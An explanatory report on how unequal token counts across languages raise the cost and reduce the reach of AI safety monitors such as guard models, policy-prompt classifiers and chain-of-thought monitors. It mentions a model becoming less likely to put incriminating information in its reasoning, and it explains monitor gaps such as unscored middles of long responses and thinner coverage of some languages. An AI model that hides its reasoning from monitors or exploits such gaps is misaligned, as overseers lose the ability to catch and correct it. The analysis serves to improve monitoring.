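# How Unequal Token Counts Across Languages Change the Cost and Reach of AI Safety Monitoring

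## What tokens are and where safety monitoring counts them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. A fixed program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before it reaches the model, and each model family has its own tokenizer. The same content usually takes more tokens in Hindi, Arabic or Odia than in English, sometimes many more.

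Companies that offer these models also run safety monitors, which automatically check what the user typed, what the model answered or how the model reasoned for harm or misbehaviour. Most of these monitors are language models too, so they also process text as tokens. Text in a language that needs more tokens might therefore cost more to monitor, take longer to check, or exceed the monitor's input limit.

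### Characters, bytes, words and tokens

People measure text in characters or words, but computers store it as bytes. The Unicode standard gives every letter, accent and sign a number, and the UTF-8 encoding stores each number in one to four bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three.

A text's character, byte and token counts can differ widely. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) gives the example of a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar. The word is a consonant with three diacritics, or four Unicode characters and twelve bytes, and GPT-4's tokenizer split it into nine tokens. The English "you" is three characters, three bytes and one token. Words are the least dependable unit because Chinese, Japanese and Burmese don't put spaces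 between them.

Even a widely spoken European language in the same alphabet as English pays something extra. Petrov and colleagues split one greeting with the same GPT-4 tokenizer:

| Language | Split | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Have · a · great · day · ! | 4 | 5 |
| Portuguese | Ten · ha · um · ó · t · imo · dia · ! | 4 | 8 |

### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use some version of byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to splitting words. The procedure starts with a corpus in which every word is split into single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Each round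 adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the designer chooses only how many rounds to run.

The toy corpus has four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first merge joins *r* to the end-of-word mark. The next three join *l* and *o* into *lo*, *lo* and *w* into *low*, and *e* and the word-final *r* into *er*. The word *lower* never occurs in the corpus, but a tokenizer that applies these merges in order will split its five letters into two tokens, *low* and *er*.

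A pair that seldom occurs is never merged into a single token, which is the main reason words in a thinly represented language break into fragments. More frequent pairs from English web text take up the vocabulary entries instead. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a single token for the string *BuyableInstoreAndOnline*, which probably came from a shop's software, but needs three tokens for the everyday Japanese character meaning "to say", as Petrov and colleagues point out.

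GPT-2 also started the procedure from bytes instead of characters. A starting vocabulary of all Unicode characters would hold more than 130,000 entries before the first merge, whereas there are only 256 possible bytes (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023, *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*). A byte-level tokenizer can encode text in any script, but a Devanagari character enters as three separate bytes and needs two merges to become one symbol. If the training corpus held too little Hindi to produce those merges, each character becomes three tokens, which is called byte fallback.

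The number of tokens in a sentence can depend heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) compares three tokenizers on a 37-character Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". The Mistral-Nemo tokenizer, which has no Odia-script tokens, produced 99 tokens. A cut-down version of OpenAI's newer tokenizer produced 39, and Shravan's own, with several hundred Odia entries added, produced 21. All three vocabularies have about 131,000 entries, so the difference comes from their contents rather than their size.

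The number of speakers doesn't determine which languages get vocabulary entries either. In *Efficiency Measured in English*, Pramod (2026) found that the vocabulary of TinyLlama, a small open model, includes 1% of the characters in the Telugu script and 28% of those in the Malayalam script, although Telugu has more speakers. Equal amounts of training text would only partly fix this, because some of the inequality comes from the scripts and from how Unicode represents them. Ahia and colleagues trained byte-level tokenizers on texts with the same content in every language, using one language per script, and varied the vocabulary from 5,000 to 50,000 entries. The gaps persisted at every size.

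Some older tokenizers instead replace a missing character with an "unknown" marker. In Pramod's figures for Odia, raw bytes made up 93.6% of TinyLlama's tokens, while unknown markers made up 87.9% of the tokens in mBERT, an older multilingual model. Raw bytes use many tokens, but they preserve the text, and a model can in principle learn to read it. An unknown marker erases the word, so a monitor built on such a tokenizer cannot find a threat in it. However, byte fallback triggers no error or warning, so an operator who never counts tokens by language will not notice it.

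### Fertility and the token ratio

Researchers use two measures of this splitting. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = tokens in the text ÷ words in the text

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, varies little for English. In *Beyond Fertility*, Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) measured it for six widely used tokenizers on news and informal text, and every value fell between 1.22 and 1.27.

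Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is a poor guide for comparing languages because they pack different amounts of meaning into a word. In *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens*, Sharma (2026) counted 21,901 words in a set of 1,012 English sentences and 16,975 in the Sanskrit translation, because Sanskrit often combines several English words into one. A tokenizer that used twice as many tokens per word in Sanskrit would therefore use only about 1.55 times as many for the same content. Fertility can also make a tokenizer look better than it is. On Odia, mBERT scores 1.10 tokens per word, better than its score on Latin script, because it replaces most Odia words with a single unknown marker.

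The token ratio, written *r*, avoids counting words. It compares the same content in two languages under one tokenizer:

*r* = tokens for the text in language L ÷ tokens for the same text in English

Researchers usually compare token counts on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into some 200 languages. They divide a language's total token count by the English total, so long sentences weigh more than short ones. Petrov and colleagues call the result a premium, while Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) call it a parity ratio in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. This ratio, *r*, is 1 for English by definition.

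The ratio has weaknesses. A wordy translation raises it regardless of the tokenizer. It also divides by the tokenizer's own English count, so a tokenizer that uses too many tokens for English looks fairer than it is. Arimbur and colleagues found that Sarvam-1, a tokenizer for Indian languages, needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does, which lowers all its ratios. Finally, *r* depends on both the language and the tokenizer, so if a chatbot and its monitor use different tokenizers, the same message has two different ratios in one system.

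At an equal price per token, *r* multiplies the cost of processing the user's text. A context window, the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, also holds only 1/*r* as much content, and this reduced capacity is the effective window. However, Arimbur and colleagues note that fixed English instructions take the same number of tokens whatever the user's language, which matters a good deal for monitoring.

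### The kinds of monitor

The most common monitor is the guard model, an often small model trained to label text safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes one with 0.8 billion parameters that reads a short description of the policy, the user's prompt and the model's response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents a guard in two forms: one judges a complete text, and the other scores every token as the main model produces it. Some recent guards write out their reasoning before the label, which adds many tokens to each decision. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guards with and without this step on the same data and found that it did not improve accuracy.

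An operator can also give the task to a general model with a policy prompt, a set of written instructions, usually in English, that is sent with every text. The operator can then change the rules by editing the prompt instead of retraining a classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a variant of this kind of model, a reasoning model with extra training in applying whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when an explainable label matters more than a fast one. The company's report on how the model performs, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), says the method takes too much time and computation to apply easily to everything on a platform. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what its own internal version reads, and sometimes runs that version after the user already has the answer.

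A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, often to catch misbehaviour by the model rather than the user. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it applied this monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The monitoring's usefulness depends on faithfulness, which is how closely the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

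### One message through a monitored system

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a message that would take 100 tokens in English. The model reasons for 1,000 tokens and replies in 400. Each monitor has a policy prompt of 300 tokens in English. Now suppose the user writes and the model replies in a language with *r* = 3 under every tokenizer in the system. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the number of extra tokens differs between checks.

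| Stage | Text it handles | English | *r* = 3, reasoning in English | *r* = 3, reasoning in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | policy, message | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Main model | message, reasoning, reply | 1,500 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Reasoning monitor | policy, message, reasoning | 1,400 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Output filter | policy, message, reply | 800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The input filter processes the message first. If the operator pays by the token, extra tokens in the message raise the cost of this step, but the filter's load rises by half rather than tripling because the policy prompt has a fixed length. The filter also adds a delay if the main model waits for its verdict. Small guards often have short input limits, so long messages may be cut off. Na's guard, LeanGuard, takes at most 512 tokens, and less of a message's content fits within that limit in a language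 with a high token ratio.

The main model then reads the message and writes its reasoning and reply one token at a time. Providers commonly charge for both input and output tokens, and the context window limits their total number. Each output token also takes time to produce.

The reasoning monitor's load depends mostly on the language in which the model reasons, a choice the user does not see. The load barely changes if the model reasons in English but more than doubles if it reasons in the user's language. Delay matters here because the monitor may have to stop an action before it happens. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and halt activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the paused action, but a task running through OpenAI's API simply stops.

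The output filter is the last stage, and the operator has to decide how often it checks the reply. *SentGuard* (2026) compares the options. Checking after every token reacts fastest but needs one guard call per token, while checking the finished response needs only one call but cannot stop the reply partway through. SentGuard itself checks each sentence as it ends, while the main model writes the next one. A reply has roughly as many sentences in Odia as in English, so a high token ratio makes each call longer but adds few calls, whereas with a check on every token, the number of calls grows in proportion to *r*.

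*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this type, which scores the output token by token. Another design classified more accurately, but token scores made streaming simpler. The successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) can save computation by screening each exchange with a lightweight probe and passing only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. The total computation then depends on how often the probe raises an alarm as well as on length. If the probe raised more false alarms in one language, monitoring that language would take more computation even at *r* = 1.

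Computing cost and delay need different figures. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds on one H100 chip to process one more token in each of 64 responses. Lenin and colleagues divide this into 0.37 milliseconds per token, which is the right figure for computing cost, but each response still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds. Whether the user notices depends on how fast the main model generates tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) makes this comparison, using generators that took 9.8 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 99.2 for the 70-billion one. As far as timings from separate experiments can be compared, a guard with a 23.7-millisecond step would keep up with the large model and slow down the small one. A guard whose tokenizer splits the language more finely than the main model's would have to take several steps for each of the main model's, and could fall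 behind for that reason alone.

The output filter may also have a length limit. HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and for longer responses they score one stretch from the beginning and another from the end. This roughly doubles the amount of text the filter can cover, but leaves the middle of a long enough response unscored.

Given the token ratio, the price list and the token limit, we can calculate whether a higher ratio makes monitoring more expensive, and by how much once the fixed English prompt is included. We can also calculate whether the monitor reads less of what people write. But this calculation can't show whether a higher ratio also makes the monitor err more. A monitor might learn to read fragmented words well, or it might fail in a language because it saw few examples of it in training, regardless of how the tokenizer splits the text.

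## How many more tokens each language needs

The first large measurements appeared in 2023. Petrov and colleagues ran FLORES-200 through 17 tokenizers and found that under each one, some languages needed at least four times as many tokens as others. GPT-4's tokenizer used 1.48 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, 3.04 times as many for Arabic and 15.05 times as many for Shan. Ahia and colleagues studied the price of OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many. These 2023 figures describe older models, because OpenAI and Meta have since replaced their tokenizers. For some languages, the ratio has fallen by more than half.

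### Ratios under current tokenizers

The best current figures come from two studies of professionally translated text, both of which report the token ratio *r*. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) used six public tokenizers to measure 124 translations of NTREX-128, a set of 1,997 English news sentences. Arimbur and colleagues used nine tokenizers to measure 25 Indian language-script pairs in FLORES-200, whose sentences come from Wikipedia.

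Both studies measured Hindi, and their ratios differ by only about 3% for each tokenizer they share, so it is reasonable to put them in one table. The Qwen column combines Qwen3 (news) and Qwen2.5 (Wikipedia), which gave identical results in all 15 languages that *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) tested. The GPT-5 family and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models also use GPT-4o's tokenizer. A dash means the study did not include that tokenizer.

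| Language | Text | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | news | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Spanish | news | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| French | news | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | news | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | news | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
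| Wolof | news | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Tahitian | news | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | news | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |
| Bengali | Wikipedia | 1.72 | – | 5.04 | 2.03 | – | 1.95 |
| Marathi | Wikipedia | 1.82 | – | 4.61 | 3.00 | – | 2.14 |
| Tamil | Wikipedia | 1.98 | – | 6.11 | 3.07 | – | 2.18 |
| Odia | Wikipedia | 5.01 | – | 9.73 | 5.58 | – | 12.93 |
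| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | Wikipedia | 13.72 | – | 8.93 | 6.44 | – | 12.45 |

The penalty is moderate for most languages. Across Serval's 124 translations, the median ratio was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The extreme ratios occur in languages whose scripts few other languages use, and these ratios depend heavily on the tokenizer. Mistral's tokenizer has the lowest ratio in the table for French and the highest for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. A statement such as "Khmer needs six times as many tokens" therefore means little unless it names the tokenizer.

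Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, but both offer a service that counts the tokens in a text. Serval sent Anthropic's service 7,991 requests, each containing one sentence, and subtracted the seven tokens that the service adds to each message. For the current generation of Claude models, the result was 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) also lists spot checks of Claude and Gemini through these services but gives no counts. For Gemini, the nearest substitute is the Gemma 3 column, because Gemma 3 shares a tokenizer with Gemini 2.0.

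### Tokens per word, per character and per meaning

Somide covers 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers, more than anyone else has for the continent. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer, the reported "premium" runs from 1.35 for Hausa to 7.36 for Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, and 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African language with its own alphabet. These premiums measure something different from the numbers in the table. Somide divides a language's tokens per word (its "fertility") by that of English, and treats the ratio as the relative number of tokens needed to express the same meaning. This is valid only if the translation has as many words as the original.

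An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a tokenizer splits 20 English words into 24 tokens, and the Zulu translation has 12 words and 33 tokens. Zulu often packs into one word what English spreads over several. English then has 1.2 tokens per word and Zulu has 2.75, so the premium by fertility is 2.75 ÷ 1.2 = 2.29. But the Zulu speaker's message takes only 33 ÷ 24 = 1.38 times as many tokens. The two measures differ by the ratio of the word counts:

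*r* = (fertility in L ÷ fertility in English) × (words in L ÷ words in English)

Here that is 2.29 × 12/20 = 1.38. The fertilities in the example are close to the 1.22 for English and 2.75 for Zulu that Somide measured with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but the word counts are made up.

French shows the same error in real data, but in the other direction. Petrov and colleagues and Somide both ran GPT-4's tokenizer on French sentences from the FLORES collection. Petrov and colleagues compared total tokens and got a French-to-English ratio of 1.60, while Somide compared tokens per word and got 1.39. The gap implies the French text has about 15% more words than the English. Somide's method therefore understates how many more tokens a language needs if it uses many short words, and overstates it if the language uses long, compound ones. Amharic attaches prepositions and pronouns to other words, so its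 true ratio is probably below 7.36, though still high.

The same caution applies to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026), which reports an average of 1.23 tokens per word for English, 2.25 for Polish, 2.66 for Ukrainian and 3.09 for Greek. Ovcharov attributes the differences entirely to the tokenizers because the texts are parallel, but texts with the same meaning still vary in word count across languages.

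Tokens per word does not work as a measure for languages written without spaces between words. Chiu reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, because a "word" in this count is any text between two spaces, which in Japanese is often a whole clause. Chiu also reports 8.8 times as many tokens per character. Petrov and colleagues find that the same tokenizer produces 3.00 times as many tokens in Japanese as in English for the same content.

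Counting tokens per character overstates the ratios for Chinese and Japanese because each character carries more meaning than a Latin letter. Chiu's table gives Chinese a ratio of 2.4 under Qwen's tokenizer, whereas Serval's comparison of translations gives 1.03. Chiu also used separate Wikipedia articles in each language instead of translations. At least one of the results cannot be right. GPT-2 averages 0.198 tokens per character in English, so Chiu's ratio of 14.9 for Russian would mean almost three tokens per Russian character. But GPT-2's tokenizer produces at most one token per byte, and a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes. The Russian sample may have been longer than the English one.

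Fertility still works for comparing two tokenizers on the same text, since the word count cancels out. In Somide's data, Amharic takes 11.9 tokens per word under Llama 3.1's tokenizer, 9.0 under GPT-4o's, 6.5 under Qwen3's and 3.0 under Gemma 4's, so an Amharic message takes about four times as many tokens with Llama 3.1 as with Gemma 4. Greek also varies in Ovcharov's data, from 2.29 tokens per word under Llama 4's tokenizer to 5.73 under Qwen3's.

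The choice of English baseline matters too. The token ratio compares speakers of a language with English speakers on the same system. To compare systems with each other, Arimbur and colleagues also divide every count by GPT-4o's English count. On that baseline, two tokenizers from the Indian company Sarvam AI come much closer together:

| Marathi under | Own English baseline | GPT-4o's English baseline |
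|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The baseline matters even more for Claude. Its tokenizer needed about 84,000 tokens for the English half of Serval's corpus, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers, and 122,000 for the French half. Relative to Claude's own English count, French has a ratio of 1.45, which is lower than under Llama 3, Qwen or DeepSeek. Relative to GPT-4o's English count, Claude's ratio is about 2.35 for French and about 1.6 for English. Both kinds of ratio are useful for monitoring, because the first measures inequality between users and the second measures the monitor's workload.

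### Why the ratio varies

Script has the largest effect on token counts, mainly because tokenizers have more vocabulary entries for some scripts than for others. Bengali and Odia are related languages, and each letter takes three bytes in both scripts, yet GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 1.72 times the English count for Bengali and 5.01 times for Odia. Kashmiri allows a more direct comparison because FLORES-200 contains it in two scripts. Sarvam-1's tokenizer needs 1.74 times the English count for Kashmiri in Devanagari and 7.25 times in Arabic script. It needs about as many tokens for Urdu and Sindhi, the other Arabic-script languages in the Indian study, so its vocabulary probably has few entries for that script.

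The contents of a vocabulary matter more than its size, as with the Odia sentence in Shravan's comparison. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries and Qwen3's has about 152,000, but Gemma 4 needs 10.7 tokens for an N'Ko word and Qwen3 needs 7.5. In Ovcharov's comparison, Llama 3.3's tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and DeepSeek's splits it into eight, although both have vocabularies of about 128,000 entries.

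Serval trained tokenizers on European Parliament proceedings, varying the share of French while keeping the vocabulary at 50,000 entries and the total amount of text constant. With no French, the French ratio was about 1.82. With 25% French, it fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut French token counts by only another 2.3% and raised English ones by 3.8%. So a modest amount of training text removes most of the penalty, at least for a language that shares an alphabet and many words with English. Ahia and colleagues' equal-data experiment suggests that languages in some other scripts would keep more of the penalty.

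Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also have high ratios. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, uses it and still needs 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English under every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tried, including those made for Indian languages. Yoruba, spoken in Nigeria and Benin, has an added difficulty because its spelling marks tone with accents and some vowels with a dot below, and Unicode has no single character for a vowel with both. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) counted tokens in 120 short texts that teach beginners to find errors in Python programs. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had the highest ratio of the paper's five languages, at 2.37, followed by Tamil at 2.09 and Hindi at 1.72.

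The exact Yoruba figure is uncertain. Roy and colleagues used machine translations that no Yoruba speakers reviewed, and they averaged the ratios of individual texts, so a three-word error message counts as much as a long explanation. Somide reports premiums for Yoruba of 1.85 on FLORES and 2.05 on news, but these are ratios of tokens per word. All three figures put Yoruba well above Hausa, a neighbouring language written without tone marks, which is consistent with the explanation that diacritics raise Yoruba's token count. Counting the tokens in the same Yoruba text with and without its diacritics would test this directly.

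Newer tokenizers have reduced the penalty for many languages, but a language with almost no entries in the old vocabulary gains nothing if the new one also leaves it out. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI expanded its vocabulary from about 100,000 to 200,000 entries. The ratio fell from 5.04 to 1.82 for Marathi, from 4.78 to 1.57 for Hindi and from 8.32 to 1.94 for Telugu. The median for the 25 Indian language-script pairs fell from 4.98 to 1.82. Odia improved less, from 12.48 to 5.01, and Santali got slightly worse, from 12.76 to 13.72. Meta's change from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 was similarly uneven. Tokens per word fell from 11.9 to 3.7 for Amharic but stayed at 10.9 for N'Ko.

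### What people type

Monitors mostly read chat messages, but these figures come from edited prose. This difference probably matters little when choosing a tokenizer. Ovcharov found that six tokenizers ranked in the same order on Ukrainian news and encyclopedia text, even though all six used more tokens per word on the encyclopedia text. Somide reports a correlation of 0.9998 between premiums on FLORES and on a second corpus, SIB-200, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because SIB-200 reuses FLORES sentences.

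The script a text is written in can affect its token count much more than its subject does. Many people in South Asia type their language in Latin letters, often mixed with English. Arimbur and colleagues measured the effect on Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages that native speakers had rewritten in Latin letters. Romanized Hindi needed 0.40 times as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari under GPT-4's tokenizer, and 0.43 times as many under Qwen2.5's. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two versions needed about the same number of tokens, with a ratio of 1.08. Under Sarvam-30B's, which has many Devanagari entries, the romanized text needed 1.23 times as many.

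The contrast is as large in real posts. The Qwen2.5 tokenizer produced 1.36 times as many tokens for 13,732 social media posts in Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English in Latin letters) as for their English translations, compared with 4.43 times as many for formal Hindi in Devanagari. A guard with that tokenizer would process roughly three times as many tokens for a user who switched to a Hindi keyboard. English words inside a native-script message also lower the count. The Bengali ratio under GPT-4o's tokenizer averaged 1.65 across the shortest texts in the Python study, but 2.11 across those written almost wholly in Bengali script.

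Dialects can need more tokens than the standard form of a language. Petrov and colleagues tested GottBERT, a German model, on parallel sentences in eight Swiss German dialects. The dialects needed 1.38 to 1.59 times as many tokens as standard German, a higher ratio than the tokenizer had for English. With ArabicBERT, the dialects of 25 Arab cities needed only 0.91 to 1.17 times as many tokens as standard Arabic, probably because the model's training text included dialects. No one has published comparable counts for informal writing in most languages, so the ratios in the main table are best read as estimates for clean, standard text.

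### The monitor's tokenizer

When a chatbot and its monitor use different tokenizers, the monitor's ratio determines how many tokens the safety check processes and how much of the message fits within the monitor's token limit. An operator who picks a chatbot because it tokenizes Hindi efficiently can still attach a monitor that does not.

Companies usually make a guard by training an existing model further. The guard normally keeps the base model's tokenizer, since a new vocabulary would require retraining part of the model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, Meta made Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen team made Qwen3Guard from Qwen3, and Google made ShieldGemma from Gemma 2. Some smaller classifiers start from XLM-R, a multilingual model that Meta released in 2019. The ratios of the base models are therefore the likely ratios of the guards:

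| Guard | Base model | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | about 1.6 | about 2.1 | – |
| XLM-R classifiers | XLM-R | 1.18 | – | – |

The first three rows use Serval's counts, and the Arabic figure for XLM-R comes from Petrov and colleagues. The ShieldGemma row is an estimate based on Chiu's per-character ratios for Gemma 2, which are 2.1 for Arabic and 1.8 for Hindi. For the four other tokenizers in both Chiu's study and Serval's, the ratio for text with the same meaning is 0.72 to 0.77 times Chiu's figure in Arabic and 1.14 to 1.21 times in Hindi. The table applies the same conversion to Gemma 2. This conversion also removes any error from unequal sample lengths, because such an error would affect every tokenizer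 in a language equally.

The ratios can differ a lot between versions of the same guard. Meta based Llama Guard 4 on Llama 4, so an Amharic message should take less than a third as many tokens in Llama Guard 4 as in Llama Guard 3.

XLM-R looks the fairest of the five. Besides its low ratio for Arabic, it needs 1.16 times as many tokens for Bulgarian as for English, and slightly fewer for Chinese than for English. But its tokenizer uses unknown markers. Petrov and colleagues give no ratio for it in Santali, Tibetan or Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, because more than 10% of the characters in those texts came out as unknown.

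The mismatch between a monitor and the model it checks can be measured by dividing their token counts for the same text, without using English as a baseline. On Arimbur and colleagues' Hindi sentences, Qwen's tokenizer produces 2.9 times as many tokens as GPT-4o's. A Hindi message that is 1,000 tokens long for an OpenAI chatbot would be about 2,900 tokens long for Qwen3Guard, while an English message of 1,000 tokens would be about 1,030. The version of Qwen3Guard that scores each token as the main model writes would therefore need nearly three scoring steps for every Hindi token the chatbot produces.

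The mismatch can be larger when the main model has a tokenizer made for the language. Sarvam-30B has a ratio of only 1.43 for Odia, so if an operator paired it with Qwen3Guard, the guard would process about seven times as many tokens as the main model for every Odia message. The guard can also process fewer tokens than the main model. A Khmer reply from a Mistral model would take less than a quarter as many tokens in gpt-oss-safeguard as in the model that wrote it. No guard in the table has the lowest count in every language. N'Ko text, for example, takes fewer tokens in Qwen3Guard than in Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard.

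The token counts on the main model's bill therefore don't reliably show how many tokens the monitor will process. To estimate that number, an operator has to run the monitor's own tokenizer on a sample of real messages. A probe that reads the main model's internal activity, like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is an exception because it has no tokenizer of its own and processes exactly the tokens that the main model does.

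## What a safety check costs in each language

A higher token ratio adds more to the bill for a safety check when user text makes up more of the monitor's input, because the policy prompt has a fixed length.

Let *S* be the number of tokens in the policy prompt and *n* the number of tokens the message would take in English. In a language with ratio *r*, the message takes *r·n* tokens. The cost of checking it, relative to the English version, is

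relative input cost = (*S* + *r·n*) ÷ (*S* + *n*)

Suppose the policy prompt has 1,500 tokens, the message would take 150 in English, and *r* = 7. That is about the ratio for Telugu under Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which Arimbur and colleagues measured at 7.02. The English check takes 1,650 tokens and the Telugu check takes 2,550, or 1.55 times as many. Without a policy prompt, the Telugu check would cost 7 times as much as the English one. This table gives the relative cost at *r* = 7 for other lengths:

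| Policy prompt | Message of 50 English tokens | 150 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 300 tokens | 1.86 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1,500 tokens | 1.19 | 1.55 | 4.00 |

The Telugu message adds 900 tokens to the check whether the policy prompt has 1,500 tokens or none, so a long prompt doesn't save Telugu users anything. It lowers the ratio of Telugu to English tokens only because it adds tokens to the English check too.

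Prompt caching has the opposite effect. Many providers discount text that begins every request, such as a policy prompt, because they can reuse the computation. Somide puts the saving at 50–90% on most platforms, and Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists the model GLM 5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $0.14 per million cached ones. With a 90% discount, the 1,500-token prompt costs as much as 150 uncached tokens. The English check then costs the equivalent of 300 tokens and the Telugu check 1,200, so the relative cost rises from 1.55 to 4, although both checks are cheaper.

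The monitor's own output adds to the cost as well. If the monitor writes *m* tokens in English, and each costs *k* times as much as an input token, the formula becomes

relative cost = (*S* + *r·n* + *k·m*) ÷ (*S* + *n* + *k·m*)

Mistral Small 4, a general model that could serve as a monitor, costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so *k* = 4. A five-token label lowers the relative cost only from 1.55 to 1.54. A 300-token explanation in English costs as much as 1,200 input tokens, more than the 900 extra tokens for Telugu, and lowers the relative cost to 1.32. If the monitor wrote its explanation in Telugu, the relative cost would be 3.84. An operator can avoid most of the extra cost by telling the monitor to answer in English.

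### Checking on a fixed budget

Some operators set a token budget and check as many messages as it allows. With *B* tokens and no policy prompt, a monitor can check *B*/*n* messages in English but only *B*/(*r·n*) in another language, so the share of traffic it checks falls to 1/*r* of the English share. Hindi news text has a ratio of 4.56 under Qwen3's tokenizer, so a budget that covers 1,000 English messages covers only 219 Hindi ones. A policy prompt makes this drop smaller too. With the 1,500-token prompt and messages that take 150 tokens in English, a budget for 1,000 English checks would cover 755 Hindi ones.

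This calculation assumes that each language gets a budget in proportion to its number of messages. If the operator instead samples at random from all its traffic, coverage falls equally in every language. Suppose half the messages are in English and half are in Telugu, with *r* = 7 and no policy prompt. The average message takes four times as many tokens as an English one, so a budget that would cover all the traffic if it were in English covers a quarter of the messages in each language.

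OpenAI's moderation service is free but rate-limited. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists limits of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and 250 to 5,000 requests a minute for each customer, depending on usage tier. In the highest tier, a customer whose requests average 100 tokens would reach both limits at the same time.

Coverage of short messages therefore falls by less than a factor of *r*. A customer in the highest tier can check 5,000 English messages a minute if each is 50 tokens long, because the request limit applies first. At *r* = 3, each message takes 150 tokens and the token limit allows 3,333 a minute, a loss of one third. If the messages are 200 tokens long in English, the token limit applies in both languages and the number falls by two thirds, from 2,500 to 833. Small customers may instead reach a daily request limit, which is the same in every language. The second-lowest tier allows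 10,000 requests a day, which a customer sending 500 a minute would use up in 20 minutes.

### What moderation services charge for

Commercial moderation services differ in billing unit as well as price. Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for any language model, charges by the token. Every customer gets 2 million tokens a month free and pays $0.10 for each further million, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page.

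Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, charges by the "text unit" of up to 1,000 characters. AWS rounds up, so a text of 5,600 characters counts as six units. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list sets the content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A second filter, for topics the operator wants to forbid, costs another $0.15 per 1,000.

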